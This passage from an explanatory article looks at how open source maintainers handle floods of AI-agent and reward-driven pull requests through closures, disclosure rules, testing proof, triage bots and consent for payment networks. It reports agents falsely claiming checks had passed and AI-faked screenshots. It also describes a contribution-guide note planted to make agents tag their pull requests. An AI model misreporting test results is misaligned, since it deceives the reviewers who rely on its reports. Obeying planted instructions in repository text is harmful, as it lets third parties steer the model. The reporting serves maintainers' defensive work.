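Other projects have made a similar change. Flue, a framework for building agents, closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, according to the newsletter Latent Space. If the maintainers decide to act on it, their own agents produce the first version. Vercel set up agents to reduce the backlog at its AI SDK by reproducing bugs, writing fixes and reviewing them. After four weeks, Vercel said the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues.

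Vercel engineer Lars Grammel explained that the team can come to trust an agent whose instructions it wrote and whose record it knows. It lacks this knowledge of a stranger's agent, even if both use the same model. However, Vercel's percentages don't show how many issues its agents closed correctly or how much time the staff spent supervising them. The Astro web framework project adds a useful check by asking whoever reported a bug to confirm that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it.

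A policy of refusing outside code is very hard to evade, but it protects only the project that adopts it. Miners who can no longer earn anything there can move to a project that is still open.

Several projects have accepted this drawback. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that the web browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* announced that the note-taking app would close newcomers' pull requests without review. One of the first replies came from someone who had contributed for a year and didn't know whether they still could.

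The longer-term danger is a shortage of maintainers. Godot (2026), which develops a game engine, says reviewing is tedious but rewarding because it helps train people who may later become reviewers. Fred Schott, who created Astro and Flue, asked what would happen to a project with very few people if they all went on vacation. Flue and tldraw still welcome discussion, which could help them find future maintainers, but discussion gives less evidence of whether someone can maintain code.

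Newcomers were already having less success before most of these closures. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* compared activity in 294 widely used projects with projections from earlier trends. After the start of 2025, the merge rate for people who contributed only once was 18.18% lower than projected. Their submissions may have become worse, maintainers may have become less patient with strangers, or both.

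### Disclosure and proof of testing

Projects that stay open often ask contributors to say whether they used AI. Hora and colleagues found this requirement in 48.8% of policies. They also found that 83.3% of policies permit or encourage AI for code, while 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is meant to help reviewers see where to look more carefully, and filling in one more line takes an honest contributor almost no effort.

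Projects' rules on disclosing AI use vary so much that a careful newcomer can still break them. RustPython wants contributors to name the AI tool in a particular format, while Requests, a Python library, tells them to remove any tag that credits an AI model as a co-author. Some projects also give newcomers a reason to lie. Mypy, for example, closes newcomers' pull requests if AI wrote most of the code with little human input, even if the work would otherwise pass.

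Deno, a system for running JavaScript, has a more sensible rule. The project promises not to penalise contributors for using AI, but rejects their work if it suspects they hid that use. This removes one reason to lie, though contributors still have another when reviewers are more sceptical of AI-written code.

Contributors rarely disclose AI use voluntarily, at least when their work is poor. Raskin and colleagues found that few slop pull requests included a disclosure from the start, and that contributors disclosed AI use in only another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures leave out people who disclosed AI use and sent good code, because maintainers had no reason to call that code slop.

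Agents can disclose that they are automated even when the people who run them do not. The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers added a note to the contribution guide promising faster merging to any automated agent that put three robot symbols in its pull request title. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests included the symbols. The maintainer guessed that agents had sent another eight, which would bring the share to about 70%, and used the symbols to review people's work first.

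The experiment Glama described is one of the few that produced a count, but it relied on a false promise. An operator who reads about the trick can tell an agent to ignore it. The written rules for llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, are more honest and instruct autonomous agents not to contribute and to remove the project from their list of targets. *To Ban or not to Ban?* warns that agents and careless people can easily bypass such rules.

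Proof of testing is more useful because it is evidence of whether the code works. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers cited missing evidence of testing for 67 slop pull requests, and bots cited it for ten. A bot at refined-github, a browser extension, asks people to include a screenshot or video. That is easy for someone who tested the change, but the evidence can be faked. Open source mentors have received AI-generated screenshots of interfaces that don't exist, and the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers saw agents claim that checks had passed when they hadn't.

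Evidence is much harder to fake if the project produces it. For a bug fix, a contributor can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and the project can run it on both versions. This would probably have exposed the sbt miner who sent a fix for a bug that no longer existed, since a proper test of that bug would have passed without the change. The check doesn't work for new features, which have no bug to reproduce, and a contributor can still write a test that checks the wrong thing.

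### Software that sorts the queue

Automated triage can sort submissions before a reviewer sees them. Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests "maybe automated" if they seem to come from an agent with no human involvement, and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. This rule can close a pull request from someone who goes on holiday after submitting it, and an agent that answers comments may still pass as a person.

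Gittensory is an app built for projects that Gittensor's miners contribute to. Its *For Maintainers* lists the labels the app can give a pull request, including "review now", "needs author", "likely duplicate" and "close or redirect". The app ignores people who aren't miners and marks confirmed miners' pull requests with a "gittensor" label, according to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Gittensory* (2026). With that label, the maintainer at sbt would have known straight away which strangers a network was paying.

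Gittensory warns miners about duplicates, too many open pull requests and anything that could reduce their reward. Reviewers benefit if miners respond by dropping duplicates and fixing mistakes. But miners can also adjust a weak change until it no longer triggers warnings, which makes the tool's labels less informative. The developer created Gittensory in May 2026, and its README contains no data on review time or merge rates.

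More thorough triage costs more. AutoGPT's triage system copies each proposed change, starts eight agents with different jobs, runs the whole program and uploads screenshots. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* praises the system but warns that it is expensive. AutoGPT also turned off a bot that commented on failed tests, because tests failed so often that the comments added to the noise.

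When software screens pull requests, mistakes matter as well as cost. Suppose a project receives 200 pull requests a month, of which 40 are worth merging, and its software catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly closes 10% of the good ones. The queue shrinks from 200 to 52, and at half an hour each, review time falls from 100 hours to 26. But the project also loses four good contributions a month. It could recover some of them if contributors can easily request a human review of a closed pull request, as long as agents don't all learn to request one too.

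### Whether a project should have to agree

People were gaming rewards for pull requests long before AI agents could write them. Every October, the cloud company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, an event to encourage open source contributions. In 2020, it offered a free T-shirt to people who made four pull requests. In the forum thread *Pull Request Spam*, started by sethclydesdale, a maintainer described a user who had opened four pull requests for four unnecessary changes, the number needed for a shirt. The maintainer then restricted contributions for a month.

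DigitalOcean changed the rules within days. A pull request now counted only if the project had opted in with a "hacktoberfest" tag and a maintainer had accepted the change. People who only wanted a shirt no longer had a reason to send changes to projects without the tag. They could still create a project, tag it and accept changes from friends, but this didn't waste anyone else's time.

Gittensor didn't follow this example at first. According to its December 2025 README, the team chose projects using public information, such as stars and numbers of contributors, and considered suggestions. It preferred active projects with contribution guidelines, but the maintainers' agreement wasn't one of its criteria. The maintainer of sbt, eed3si9n, later had to send Gittensor a pull request to get the project removed.

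There is a reasonable case for not requiring consent. Open source licences let anyone change the code, and maintainers can reject any contribution. Companies routinely pay employees to improve other people's projects without asking the maintainers first. If Gittensor had needed permission, sbt's maintainer might have ignored a request from an unfamiliar crypto network, and sbt would have missed some good fixes.

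Gittensor bases payment on the maintainer's decision to merge a change. An employee normally receives a salary whether or not a particular change is merged, and so has less reason to press for a quick decision. If an employee causes trouble, the maintainer can also complain to the employer, whereas blocking one miner at sbt did not stop the next one.

Requiring maintainers' consent would let them set terms before work begins. They could open only certain issues to miners, limit the number of submissions, or ask to be paid for reviews. Letting projects opt out would protect them less, because many maintainers would learn about the scheme only after their review queue had filled up.

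When a network asks a project for consent, it could avoid the false claims of ownership that tea attracted by accepting registrations only from people who already have write access. If the project has several maintainers, the network would also need to ask those who review the code, since the person who signs up for a share of the rewards may not be one of them.
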